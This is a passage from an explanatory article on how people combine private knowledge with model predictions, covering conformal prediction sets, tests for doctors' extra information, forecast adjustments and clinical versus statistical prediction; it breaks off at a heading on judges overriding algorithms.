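A doctor who sees only a prediction set can't do the calculation, because the set doesn't supply the first factor. In the melanoma example, the software lists every diagnosis with a probability of at least 10%, so the set "harmless" looks the same whether the model gave melanoma 0.1% or 9.9%. After a report of a changed lesion, with a ratio of 4, the risk would be 0.4% in the first case and 30.5% in the second. A biopsy is right if the model's probability was above 2.7%, but the doctor can't tell from the set whether it was. The coverage guarantee doesn't supply the missing probability either, because its error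 rate is an average over all sets.

A prediction set also omits the relative probabilities of the answers it lists. In the first worked example, a cut-off of 0.38 produced a set containing psoriasis and eczema. The set would be the same whether the model gave psoriasis 0.50 and eczema 0.40, or psoriasis 0.62 and eczema 0.38. Private evidence that favours eczema by a ratio of 1.5 would make eczema the likelier diagnosis in the first case but leave psoriasis ahead in the second.

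A doctor could recover some of the missing information from experience. Hullman and colleagues describe an ideal user who knows how often each diagnosis is correct for each possible set. If 3% of patients whose set contained only "harmless" turned out to have melanoma, the doctor could start from 3% and apply the likelihood ratio that holds among those patients. But this takes many records, since seven diagnoses can form 128 sets. The doctor would also no longer need the coverage level, because the records already show how often each set is wrong.

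### Four ways of using a set

Hullman and colleagues conclude that no single procedure is best for a user who wants to minimise expected loss and has only the prediction set. They formalise several strategies that people might follow. None was designed for private information, and they handle it poorly when it favours an answer outside the set.

The first strategy is to check one's own answer against the set, as some participants in an earlier trial of set displays said they did. In the formal version, the user assigns a total probability of $1-\alpha$ to the listed answers and $\alpha$ to the unlisted ones, then divides each total in proportion to their earlier beliefs. If the set is "harmless" and the guarantee is 90%, melanoma gets 10% whatever the user believed earlier. A doctor who had put melanoma at 25.8% because the lesion had changed lowers that to 10%, and so does a doctor who was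 99% sure of melanoma after reading a biopsy report.

The result also depends on the order in which the doctor learns things. A doctor who hears about the change before seeing the set ends at 10%, while one who sees the set first and then applies the ratio of 4 ends at 30.8%. The evidence is the same, so at least one of these figures must be wrong, and in this example both are. Hullman and colleagues therefore classify the strategy as non-Bayesian. They also describe a variant in which the user extends the set to similar diagnoses, which would help here only if melanoma resembled a diagnosis already in the set.

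A second strategy is to divide probability equally among the answers in the set and give every other answer a probability of zero. This is the worst strategy for using private information about an unlisted answer, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. Private information can help the doctor choose between listed answers, but only if it is applied after the probability is divided.

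Third, a user with little time may treat the set as a guide to what to investigate. Hullman and colleagues connect this to economic models of "rational inattention", in which people weigh the benefit of information against the effort of obtaining it. It may be worth checking three possible labels but not a thousand. If the set omits melanoma, the remote doctor may not ask whether the lesion has changed, and so may never obtain the private information.

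The fourth strategy is to guard against the worst listed case. For each action, the user finds the largest loss that any listed answer could cause, then chooses the action where that loss is smallest.

| Strategy | Melanoma after a reported change | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule with the model's 8% | 25.8% | Biopsy |
| Check an earlier belief against the set | 10% | Exactly at the threshold |
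| Spread belief equally over the set | 0% | No biopsy |
| Guard against the worst listed case | Not considered | No biopsy |

Even without private information, a user with a poor strategy can lose the benefit of the prediction set. Hullman and colleagues point out that the non-Bayesian strategies may do better or worse than ignoring the set and relying on overall frequencies, depending on the problem.

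### When worst-case reasoning is optimal

Guarding against the worst listed case has a mathematical justification. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, consider a user who doesn't want the best average result but a result that is good enough with high probability. For each case, the user chooses an action $a(X)$ and states a level of benefit $\nu(X)$ that the action should achieve. These statements have to be correct in at least a share $1-\alpha$ of cases:

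$$\Pr\big[u(a(X), Y) \ge \nu(X)\big] \ge 1-\alpha,$$

where $u$ measures how good an action is for a given true answer. Subject to this condition, the user wants the average stated level to be as high as possible. In finance, the corresponding measure is called value at risk.

Suppose that the user knows only the prediction set and its marginal coverage, and that $\alpha$ is below one half. Kiyani and colleagues prove that the best rule is then

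$$a(C) = \arg\max_a \min_{y \in C} u(a, y),$$

which means choosing the action whose worst result over the listed answers is best. It is optimal in the sense that no other rule does better in the least favourable population consistent with the coverage guarantee.

Whenever the set contains the true answer, which happens in at least $1-\alpha$ of cases, the user does at least as well as they would under the worst answer in the set. Roughly speaking, a more optimistic statement would not be safe, because a user who knows nothing else can't rule out a population in which the worst listed answer is always the true one.

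Kiyani and colleagues also show that sets can keep all the information useful for this purpose. Even a user who knew the full distribution of features and outcomes could do no better than to apply this rule to a well-designed set. The best design depends on the user's benefits and losses, so a set that is best for one decision may be poor for another. Their algorithm, Risk-Averse Calibration, builds such sets from any model's probabilities and keeps the usual coverage guarantee. For users who want to minimise expected loss, they recommend calibrated probabilities instead.

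In the melanoma example, the set "harmless" leads to no biopsy and a stated loss of zero. That set is correct for 92% of the 1,000 patients, as required, but for only 74.2% of those with a changed lesion. A doctor who knows about the change and wants 90% assurance can't exclude melanoma, which has a probability of 25.8%, so the set must include both diagnoses. The worst loss is then 9 without a biopsy and 1 with one, so a doctor who wants to minimize the worst loss now chooses a biopsy.

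The theorem is still correct, but it applies to a user whose action depends only on the set. Kiyani and colleagues extend their results to guarantees within chosen groups. These groups must be defined by the model's features, so a change that only the doctor knows about can't define one.

Their kind of caution also ignores how bad the results are in the remaining 10% of cases, which is a problem even without private information. With an 8% risk of melanoma, a doctor following it would not do a biopsy, whether a missed melanoma is 9 times or 9,000 times as bad as a needless biopsy. A doctor who fears a rare disaster would need a much lower error rate.

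Worst-case reasoning can also justify trusting probabilities. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) studies forecasts that lack full calibration, which is hard to achieve when there are many possible answers. It proves that if a forecast meets a weaker condition called decision calibration, a cautious user should still act as if it were correct. This user, too, chooses an action from the forecast alone.

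### Forcing a choice from the set

Some systems make the user choose from the prediction set, so the user doesn't have to decide how to use it. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested this with 2,751 people recruited online. Participants made 194,407 predictions about 1,200 distorted photos, each showing one of 16 things, such as a dog, a truck or an oven. People working alone were right 76.0% of the time, and the classifier used to build the sets was right 84.8%.

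In the strict version, participants could choose only a listed answer. In the lenient version, they could also choose "Other" and give an unlisted one. Participants were more accurate with the strict version at every error rate in the competitive range, even though the lenient version let them answer correctly when the list omitted the right answer. In the lenient version, they did this less often than they gave a wrong answer when the right one was listed.

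The case for the restriction is that users don't have to judge when to trust the model, because the developer does so by choosing the length of the sets. Shorter sets make the choice easier but omit the correct answer more often. If every set contains only the model's top answer, the user's accuracy equals the model's, and if every set contains all the answers, users choose without the model's help. So if the developer can find the best setting, users will do at least as well on average as they or the model would alone. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez developed a method that searches for this setting using people's actual choices. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) extends the approach to series of decisions, with a similar promise about average performance.

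However, the photo experiment didn't test private information. Participants saw the same distorted photos the classifier was given, so a participant who chose "Other" had interpreted the photo differently, not used a fact the classifier lacked. The results are good evidence against letting people overrule a more accurate model when both have the same evidence, but they don't show that a doctor who has just heard that a lesion has changed should have to choose "harmless".

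Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, measure the harm caused by the restriction. They say a system causes harm when a person would have been right alone but is wrong with the system. They assume that shortening a set never turns a person's right answer into a wrong one as long as the set still contains the true answer. Under this assumption, harm occurs exactly when the person would have been right alone and the set omits the true answer. No experiment can check the assumption directly, because nobody can observe the same person making the same decision with two different sets. A weaker, testable version gives upper and lower limits on the harm, but these are often far apart.

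Using the same kind of photos, Straitouri and colleagues found some harm at every setting that restricted choice. Greater accuracy could also come with more harm, and the most accurate systems exceeded a harm limit of 1%. Their method lets a developer set such a limit in advance and calibrate the sets to stay within it. The method requires only the true answers and the answers people gave without help. If doctors gave those answers after talking to their patients, the calculation would include cases where the restriction forced a doctor with private information into a mistake.

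In the melanoma example, a system that forces the doctor to accept "harmless" prevents 92 needless biopsies but causes 32 more missed melanomas, so the loss rises even though more decisions are right. Straitouri and colleagues acknowledge that their definition treats all wrong answers as equally harmful. Their limit also applies to average harm across all patients. The 32 harmed patients are 3.2% of the total, which would satisfy a 5% limit, but 25.8% of those with a changed lesion.

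A hospital could keep most of the benefit of the restriction by allowing an unlisted answer only when the doctor names a relevant fact that the model didn't receive. This would still prevent doctors from overruling the model merely because they read the photo differently. The photo experiments can't show whether doctors would use this exception well.

### When a calibrated prediction makes a decision worse

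So far, the doctor's decision hasn't affected what the model estimates, because a biopsy doesn't change whether a patient already has melanoma. But many models predict a future outcome, such as survival, that depends on treatment. To use such a prediction, a doctor has to know how the past patients in the model's data were treated.

*2-Step Agent* (Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts that a cancer patient has two months to live. Aggressive treatment might help if past patients received little treatment, but if they received the heaviest treatment available, the same prediction is a reason to spare the patient from it. Nyberg and colleagues model a perfectly rational user who first uses the prediction to update their beliefs about past patients and the treatment, and then chooses a treatment.

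They show with exact numbers that this can go wrong even if the model is perfectly calibrated. Suppose a patient's outcome is

$$Y = X + E \cdot A + \text{noise},$$

where higher values are better, $A$ is the number of units by which the dose exceeds a standard dose, and $E$ is the effect of each extra unit. In reality $E = 1$, and past patients received one unit above the standard on average. A calibrated model that isn't given the dose predicts $X + 1$. It would make the same predictions, and be just as well calibrated, if extra units were harmful ($E = -1$) and past patients had received one unit below the standard.

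A doctor now sees a patient with $X = 1$. The doctor correctly expects an extra unit to help and plans to give it, but is wrongly certain that past patients received one unit less than the standard. On that assumption, the model should predict $1 - E$. It predicts 2, so the doctor concludes that $E = -1$ and cancels the extra unit. The patient's expected outcome is then 1, but would have been 2 without the model.

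This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, because one of the doctor's own probabilities is badly wrong, and flawless reasoning carries the error into the decision.

Nyberg and colleagues also ran simulations in which a doctor chose between two doses of chemotherapy after seeing a prediction from a model trained on 1,000 patients. In each simulation, one of the doctor's beliefs was wrong. When the doctor was wrong about how well the treatment worked, seeing the prediction usually corrected the belief and could improve outcomes. When the doctor was wrong about past doses, seeing the prediction could distort a correct belief about the treatment and make outcomes worse. The simulations used artificial data, simple linear relationships and a single prediction per doctor, so they show that such harm is possible but not how common it is in hospitals.

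In the exact example, the remedy is to tell the doctor the average past dose. The doctor then expects the model to predict $1 + E$, concludes from the prediction of 2 that $E = 1$, and gives the extra unit. Better calibration would not have helped, because the model was already perfectly calibrated.

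## Testing whether the user knows something the model does not

The examples so far have stated what the doctor knows and how strongly it points to a diagnosis, but a real hospital starts without either fact. It may have records of the model's predictions, the doctors' decisions and the patients' outcomes, and it has to work out from these whether its doctors have useful information that the model lacks.

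Comparing a user's accuracy with the model's doesn't show whether the user knows something the model does not. In the melanoma example, a doctor who ordered biopsies for changed lesions was right less often than a model that called every lesion harmless, even though the doctor had useful information that the model lacked. If the doctor had been more accurate, that wouldn't have shown extra information either, because the doctor might only have read the same photo better.

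### Swapping judgements between matched patients

The test that Alur and colleagues developed in 2023 compares patients whom no model could tell apart. Write $H$ for the doctor's recorded judgement. If the doctor has no useful private information, then $H$ is unrelated to the outcome among patients with the same features:

$$Y \perp H \mid X.$$

The test looks for evidence against this hypothesis:

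1. Pair up patients whose features are the same, or as similar as possible.
2. Count the errors in the doctor's real judgements.
3. For each pair, toss a coin. If it lands heads, exchange the two patients' judgements. Then count the errors again.
4. Repeat step 3 many times, for example 1,000.
5. Find the share of these shuffled datasets that have as few errors as the real one. This is, roughly, the p-value.

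A swap changes the number of errors only if the doctor treated the two patients differently and their outcomes also differed, which is not true of most pairs. Suppose the 1,000 melanoma patients form 500 random pairs. On average, about 26 pairs will contain a patient with melanoma who had a biopsy and a healthy patient who didn't, so a swap turns two right decisions into two wrong ones. In about 4 pairs, only the healthy patient had a biopsy, so a swap corrects both decisions. If the doctor had no private information, the two kinds of pair would be equally likely, and a split as uneven as 26 to 4 would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 times.

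When the features match exactly, skill alone can't produce this result. A doctor who used only the photo would have no basis for treating the two patients differently, so any difference in treatment would be random.

Inexact matches weaken the test, because the doctor may treat two patients differently on the basis of something the model also received. For a test at significance level $\alpha$ with $L$ pairs and $K$ shuffled datasets, Alur and colleagues prove that the probability of a false alarm is at most

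$$\alpha + \big[1 - (1-\varepsilon)^L\big] + \frac{1}{K+1},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is how far the worst-matched pair departs from a fair coin toss. Exact matches make $\varepsilon$ zero. But if $\varepsilon$ is just one percentage point, 100 pairs push the middle term to 0.63, and the guarantee is useless. Using more pairs makes real information easier to detect but forces the analyst to accept worse matches.

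### Emergency doctors and bleeding patients

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals with acute gastrointestinal bleeding between 2014 and 2018. Emergency doctors had to decide whom to admit. The Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard tool for this decision, combines nine facts such as pulse, blood pressure and haemoglobin into a number from 0 to 23. Guidelines allow hospitals to send home patients who score 0 or 1. The score does not include whether a patient takes blood thinners, which can make bleeding worse, but a doctor can ask.

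The researchers treated each admission as a prediction that the patient would need urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, die within 30 days, or go home and return within 30 days. About 42% of patients had one of these bad outcomes.

| Who or what decides | Patients admitted | Right decisions | Admitted, of those with a bad outcome | Sent home, of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
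| Admit if score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if score is above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Admit if score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The doctors were less accurate than all three rules, but they passed the test easily. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values for all nine inputs, swapping the doctors' decisions would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed them in 2 (p < 0.001). Each of these swaps adds or removes one missed bleed and one needless admission, so the result doesn't depend on how much worse one is than the other.

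So no algorithm limited to these nine inputs could fully reproduce what the doctors contributed. A better algorithm with more inputs might. The score sorts haemoglobin and other measurements into a few bands, for instance, so a doctor who read the exact figure had information that the score lacked but the hospital's computers held. (The researchers obtained similar results with other definitions of the features.)

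The extra information may also come from something other than talking to patients. If one of the three hospitals admitted people more readily and also received sicker patients, the real decisions would fit the outcomes better than swapped ones even if no doctor had learned anything from a patient. Admission can also affect the recorded outcome. An admitted patient may receive urgent treatment, which counts as a bad outcome, while a similar patient sent home is recorded as having a bad outcome only if they die or return. Alur and colleagues argue that this problem is much smaller here than usual because a specialist, not the emergency doctor, decides on treatment, and because the records show who came back.

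### Groups that a class of models can't separate

A hospital would also like to know which patients benefit from a doctor's judgement, but exact matching produces groups too small to show this. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) sorted 2,893 of the bleeding patients by the nine inputs and got 669 groups, most with only a handful of members.

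Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, offer a way to form larger groups. The analyst first chooses a class of models $\mathcal F$ that someone could realistically use, such as all small decision trees. A group of cases $S$ is indistinguishable to that class if none of its models can predict the outcome within the group to any useful degree. Formally, for every model $f$ in $\mathcal F$,

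$$\big|\mathrm{Cov}\big(f(X), Y \mid X \in S\big)\big| \le \eta,$$

where the covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together, and $\eta$ is a small tolerance. Patients in such a group can have different features, as long as the differences don't help any of these models.

Software can find such groups using methods developed for multicalibration, which means calibration both overall and within each of many specified groups. It then fits a straight line in each group to predict the outcome from the human judgement. If the judgement carries no information in a group, the line is flat and the judgement does not affect the prediction.

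Within each group, this simple method has a lower squared error than any model in the class by at least $4\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y,H)^2 - 2\eta$. Fitting a straight line to $H$ reduces the squared error by $\mathrm{Cov}(Y,H)^2/\mathrm{Var}(H)$, and the 4 comes from the fact that $\mathrm{Var}(H)$ is at most 1/4 when $H$ lies between 0 and 1. For the melanoma patients, whose features are all identical, the covariance between biopsy and melanoma is 0.022, so the guaranteed reduction in squared error is about 0.002. The actual reduction is 0.0045.

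Unlike exact matching, this approach doesn't show whether people add something because they have information outside $X$ or because they have the skill to use $X$ in a way that no model in the class can.

The chest X-ray study in the same paper measured skill, since the radiologists had only the X-ray, as the models did. Alur and colleagues compared three radiologists with eight leading models on 500 images, looking for a partly or fully collapsed lung. They treated the majority opinion of five other radiologists as the correct answer. Overall, the radiologists and the models did about equally well. But all eight models gave a positive answer for the same 148 images, and within that group the radiologists could still tell some healthy patients from ill ones.

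The paper describes the radiologists as outperforming every model on these 148 patients, but that result depends on its measure, a correlation that is zero for any model that gives every patient the same answer. The published rates imply that 106 of the patients were ill and 42 were healthy. The first radiologist cleared 18 healthy patients but missed 17 ill ones, and so was right about 107 patients, compared with 106 for the models. The second was right about 97. If a missed illness is much worse than a false alarm, letting either radiologist overrule the models would do harm.

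In a second experiment, people had information that the models lacked. They looked at photos of teams that had attempted an escape room and guessed which teams had succeeded. The models were small decision trees that received only 33 facts about each photo, such as the number of people and their ages. The combined model was right 72.2% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the best group of people. Yet within every group of photos that the trees couldn't tell apart, people's guesses added information about which teams had succeeded. A model that processed the photos directly might have captured that information.

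For the bleeding patients, decision trees reduced the 669 groups to seven. Doctors' decisions were still informative within these groups, but using them lowered the squared error on 724 new patients only from 0.1442 to 0.1362, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Alur and colleagues then considered policies that, for each group of patients, admit everyone, send everyone home, or leave the decision to the doctor. One policy left a single group to doctors and automated 86% of decisions. It admitted 97.4% of patients with bad outcomes and 53.6% of those without, compared with 99.7% and 77.0% for doctors alone. The 97.4% is below the guideline minimum of 99%. The reduction in admissions among patients without bad outcomes may owe little to the doctors, because admitting everyone with a score above 2 gives rates of about 97% and 57% on the full dataset. The researchers also compared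 all 2,187 possible policies on the same 724 patients, so the best results may overstate how well those policies work.

### What the extra information is worth

Information can pass these tests and still be useless for a decision. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, measure it by its effect on payoffs instead. Let $R(D)$ be the best average payoff that anyone could achieve from the signals $D$, using Bayes' rule and the true frequencies. The complementary value of a signal $V$ to someone who already has $D$ is

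$$R(D \cup V) - R(D).$$

The signals can be recorded decisions, so the same formula measures what a person adds to a model and vice versa.

In their example, getting caught in the rain without an umbrella costs 100 and carrying one on a dry day costs 50, so an umbrella is worth taking when the chance of rain is above one third. Suppose someone decides each morning before seeing a computer forecast, with these results over 100 days:

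| Forecast | Person's choice | Days | Rainy days | Chance of rain | Best choice given both | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet | Umbrella | 30 | 24 | 80% | Umbrella | 300 |
| Wet | No umbrella | 10 | 2 | 20% | No umbrella | 200 |
| Dry | Umbrella | 20 | 2 | 10% | No umbrella | 200 |
| Dry | No umbrella | 40 | 2 | 5% | No umbrella | 200 |

The lowest possible loss is 900 with both signals, 1,100 with the forecast alone and 1,600 with the person's choice alone. Adding the person's choice to the forecast therefore reduces the loss by 200, and adding the forecast to the person's choice reduces it by 700. The person's choice suits the weather on only 72 days, against 82 for the forecast, but it still helps because of the ten days when the forecast was wet and the person left the umbrella at home. When the forecast is dry, rain is twice as likely if the person takes an umbrella, but knowing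 this doesn't reduce the loss because 5% and 10% are both far below one third.

The combined value of several signals can differ from the sum of their separate values. If an outcome depends only on whether two coin tosses match, knowing one toss doesn't help predict it, but knowing both reveals it.

Guo and colleagues applied the measure to chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, using blood tests to establish which patients had heart problems. They reduced each radiologist's report to "positive", "negative" or "uncertain". Each of five image models contained at least 20% of the total available value that the reports had not captured, and the reports also added value to every model. In a second dataset, 5,524 people judged whether videos were deepfakes. A model's predictions contained about 65% of the available value. People's own judgements contained about 15%, and only 30% after they had seen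 the model's predictions.

The measure should also help an organisation choose a model. Amin and colleagues explain that a model can become more accurate by improving on things its user already knows, which adds little to their joint decisions. Guo and colleagues tested this with 421 people who guessed house prices. They built two equally accurate models, one of which had much more information that people lacked. That model reduced people's errors by 6.24 percentage points and the other by 5.96, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.555). The model with more new information was clearly more helpful only when an added explanation highlighted that information. The participants gained less than the measure's upper limit, which assumes ideal users.

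Estimates of the value can also be rough. An analyst has to estimate the chance of each outcome for every combination of signals, and three standard methods gave values of 0.076, 0.086 and 0.108 for the same X-ray information.

### When expertise doesn't change the decision

In *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) object to using tests for extra information to decide where people should review a model's work. They give a computer-checked proof that the value of consulting a person equals the average regret from keeping the model's preferred action after learning the person's judgement. As with any other information, that value is zero if no possible judgement would change the action.

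They compared five radiologists with a model on five conditions, varying only the payoffs. For each of the 25 combinations of radiologist and condition, they checked whether the radiologist's opinion had the most decision value in the cases where it improved the prediction most. When both kinds of error were equally bad, the two measures were positively correlated in all 25 combinations, with an average correlation of 0.48. When a false alarm was five times as bad as a missed illness, 18 of the 25 combinations had no decision value. Even among the cases where the radiologist and the model disagreed most, the radiologist's opinion had no estimated value in an average of 97%.

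This affects which cases a hospital should send to its reviewers. When payoffs were equal and reviewers had time for a tenth of the cases, choosing those with the highest expected decision value gained 0.088 per case. Choosing those where the radiologist would add the most predictive information gained 0.046, only slightly more than the 0.039 from choosing at random. Choosing the cases closest to the decision threshold gained 0.074, and with some other payoffs it did about as well as the full method.

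Errors in the estimated probabilities can make a human signal seem useful for a decision when it isn't. In simulations where the signal was worthless for the decision, Shah and colleagues distorted the odds by a factor of about 2.7, and the method found value in up to 40% of cases. The radiologists in this study also had only the images, and other radiologists' opinions served as the ground truth, so the results again reflect skill more than private information. But the formula applies to any source of information, including a further test or a feature the model lacks.

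### Can set size price a missing feature?

A developer who uses conformal prediction could also check whether adding a feature makes the prediction sets shorter at the same coverage. If it does, the feature must have given the model information. *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain* (Zhang and Bates, 2026) shows how far this reasoning holds.

The penalty for a set is the number of answers in it, plus $1/\lambda$ if the set misses the truth. Including an answer with probability $p$ adds 1 to the penalty for size and reduces the penalty for missing the truth by $p/\lambda$ on average, so the best set contains every answer with a probability of at least $\lambda$. Split conformal prediction with the simple score builds the same kind of set, using calibration to choose the cut-off. The information in a feature at cut-off $\lambda$, written $I_\lambda$, is how much the feature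 lowers the smallest achievable average penalty.

Zhang and Bates prove that, apart from errors due to calibration and imperfect models, the average reduction in set size lies between the values of $I_\lambda$ at two cut-offs, the one used with the feature and the one used without it. They also prove that averaging $I_\lambda$ over all cut-offs from 0 to 1 gives Shannon's mutual information, the standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another. Set size therefore reflects the part of this information that matters near one cut-off. In 11 classification settings, violations of the bounds shrank as the samples grew.

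In the melanoma example, suppose the hospital adds the missing feature by recording whether each lesion has changed, and retrains the model. The model now gives melanoma a probability of 25.8% if the lesion has changed and 5.5% if it hasn't, instead of 8% for everyone. The hospital then calibrates a single threshold on 1,000 patients in the usual proportions.

| Coverage target | Average set size without the feature | With the feature | Reduction |
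|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 95% | 2 | 1.124 | 0.876 |

For biopsy decisions, the feature cuts the total loss from 720 to 524 at both coverage levels. Set size doesn't measure this reduction because it doesn't depend on how bad each error is. At 90%, every patient gets the set "harmless" with or without the feature, so judged by set size the feature appears to have no value. At 95%, the original model lists both diagnoses for everyone, while the new one does so only for patients with a changed lesion.

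The method also can't estimate the value of a fact that nobody has recorded. A hospital would have to collect the fact for a trial group, train models with and without it, and compare their prediction sets on further patients. A poor model could hide a useful feature, and with few calibration cases, a deliberately blurred or noisy feature sometimes seemed more informative than the original. Set size is a reasonable way to choose among candidate features when the aim is shorter lists. Once a hospital has the trial data and knows its losses, it can directly calculate how much the feature improves its decisions.

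### The data these tests need

All these methods need outcomes, preferably ones that don't depend on the user's decision. If a child-protection hotline learns about harm only in the families it investigates, an analyst can't check whether screeners were right to dismiss the other calls.

The methods also need judgements that users recorded before they saw the model's output, since later ones may partly repeat it. The methods can detect only information that affects what users record. If a doctor hears about a changed lesion but still decides against a biopsy, the recorded decision does not show that the doctor knew about the change. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) acknowledges the same weakness in benchmarks based on the best achievable payoff, which assume that the analyst has all the relevant information available to the person.

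The swap test can also miss real information when there are too few similar cases. With 100 melanoma patients instead of 1,000, it would have only about three pairs that could affect the result. Even if all three favoured the doctor, that would happen by chance one time in eight. A hospital shouldn't conclude from such a result that its doctors have nothing to add.

A clear positive result doesn't identify what the user knows. The bleeding study can't show whether doctors were responding to blood thinners, a patient's appearance or something else, so a developer can't tell from it which feature to add. It also doesn't give doctors a rule for combining their judgement with the score. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, study decision-makers who are unsure how good each source of information is. They find that these decision-makers can adopt strategies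 guaranteed to improve their expected results if the model's errors tend to be in the opposite direction to their own. A hospital with records of both the doctors' and the model's predictions could check whether their errors follow this pattern.

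## How well people combine what they know with a model's output

A doctor may know something useful that a model does not and still make worse decisions than the model. Psychologists have collected evidence of this by comparing experts' judgements with simple statistical formulas, a subject they call clinical versus statistical prediction. Paul Meehl started the debate with a book in 1954. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes a later preface in which Meehl reports that no more than 5% of 136 studies from many fields favoured the experts.

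Some of these experts had more information than the formula that beat them. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, describe a study of parole in Pennsylvania by J. Carroll and colleagues. Interviewers met each prisoner and rated the risk of future crime, and the parole board went against their recommendations only once in 743 decisions. About a quarter of the parolees failed within a year, for example by absconding or committing a crime. The interviewers' ratings were almost unrelated to who failed, with a highest correlation of 0.06 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). A formula that used three facts from the prisoner's file (type of offence, number of convictions and recent violations of prison rules) had a correlation of 0.22. That is still a poor prediction, but the interviewers had the same three facts and had also talked to the prisoner.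 Outcomes are known only for the 85% of prisoners whom the board released, so the interviewers may have been right about the other 15%.

A 1972 study by H. Einhorn suggests that experts can notice things that matter but lose most of their value when forming a single judgement. Pathologists examined biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease, then a fatal cancer, and rated each slide on nine features and on overall severity. The overall rating had little relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the pathologists' own nine ratings predicted survival modestly well.

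### The broken leg

Meehl also gave the best-known example of when to depart from a formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but his doctor then reports that the professor has just broken his leg. Nobody should keep to the 90%. If a newly broken leg is a hundred times rarer among people like him who go out than among those who stay at home, the probability falls to 8%.

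The broken leg is private information that is unusually easy to use. It is a definite fact, the formula clearly doesn't include it, and anyone can see that it makes a trip to the cinema much less likely. Broken legs are also too rare for a statistician to estimate their effect from past trips to the cinema, so adding them to the formula isn't a realistic alternative.

People tend to think they have found a "broken leg", a decisive fact that the model lacks, when they haven't. Robyn Dawes, a psychologist at the University of Oregon, introduced a minimum combination of grades and test scores for applicants to its graduate programme. He told the admissions committee that it would see only applicants above the line, then included some below it who had a particular strength that grades and tests didn't reflect. His colleagues didn't notice, and they rated none of these applicants highly enough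 to have a chance of a place. For every applicant below the line with a special strength, there was one above it with a comparable strength. The experiment measured the committee's opinions, not how the students would have done, but it shows how a fact that looks exceptional in one file can be common among applicants.

Yaniv and Hogarth (1993), in *Judgmental versus statistical prediction*, argue that whether people or formulas predict better depends on how much contextual information there is and whether both have it. Dawes and colleagues similarly divided most studies into those where both had the same information and those where the expert had all of the formula's information and more. In the first group, the formulas always did better. Those studies compare skill in weighing evidence, so they don't show what private information is worth.

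The few exceptions in favour of experts include medical studies in which the doctors knew more than the model. In one, by Brannen, Godfrey and Goetter, an intensive care specialist who had examined the patients and taken their histories made better predictions than APACHE-II, a score of how ill a patient is. A later version, APACHE-III, outperformed doctors' judgements of who would survive to leave hospital. Dawes and colleagues suggest that the specialist may have noticed something predictive at the bedside, and recommend adding such observations to the formula. This is good advice for anything that doctors can record in many patients, but it doesn't help with a rare fact such as a broken leg.

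They are also pessimistic about showing experts a formula's answer and letting them improve on it. In the few settings researchers had tried, the experts' revised answers were worse than the formula's. Arkes, Dawes and Christensen asked people which of several baseball players had won an award, and told them that the player on the higher-placed team had won 70% of the time. People who knew little about baseball did better than the experts, apparently because they followed the rule more often. On average, both groups would have done better by following it every time.

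### Managers who adjust sales forecasts

Many companies keep both the computer's sales forecast and the version that staff have adjusted, which provides a much larger test of the same procedure. For *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, Fildes and Goodwin (2007) collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies based in Britain: a retailer, a food company, a drug company and a maker of cleaning products. They also interviewed the forecasters and sat in on the meetings where managers approved the changes. The software extrapolates from past sales and does not take into account other things staff may know about, such as a promotion next month or a competitor's price cut.

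Outside the retailer, the forecasters' adjustments reduced the average error by only 3.6 percentage points. Large adjustments tended to improve accuracy, while small ones made little difference or made it worse. Downward adjustments helped much more than upward ones, more than a third of which went in the wrong direction. If the forecasters had been allowed only to lower forecasts, the gain would have been over 20 points.

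Fildes and Goodwin think that the size of an adjustment reflects the quality of the reason for it. Senior managers will notice if a large change goes wrong, so a forecaster makes one only with reliable information about a coming event. Many small changes are reactions to random movements in the sales graph, for which people readily invent explanations. The poor record of upward changes probably comes from optimism, which colleagues in sales and marketing encourage. This account is plausible, but the companies' records can't confirm it. In a separate survey of 149 forecasters, 69% of companies claimed to record the reason for each adjustment, yet none of the four companies in the study did so effectively.

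At the retailer, upward adjustments more than doubled the average error, from 32% to 65%. But the forecasters were often estimating a level that demand would seldom exceed, and might raise a forecast of 500 units to 550 so that the shops wouldn't run out. A sensible stock level looks like a bad forecast when it is measured against the most likely demand, so anyone who counts a user's departures from a model as errors should first find out what the user was trying to achieve. The retailer still had a problem, because it had never decided how often it was willing to run out or checked whether the adjustments led to overstocking.

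Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, found that forecasters' adjustments raised average accuracy in three of four companies, and developed statistical models to remove the optimism in those adjustments. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, reanalysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of the products.

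### Judges who override an algorithm

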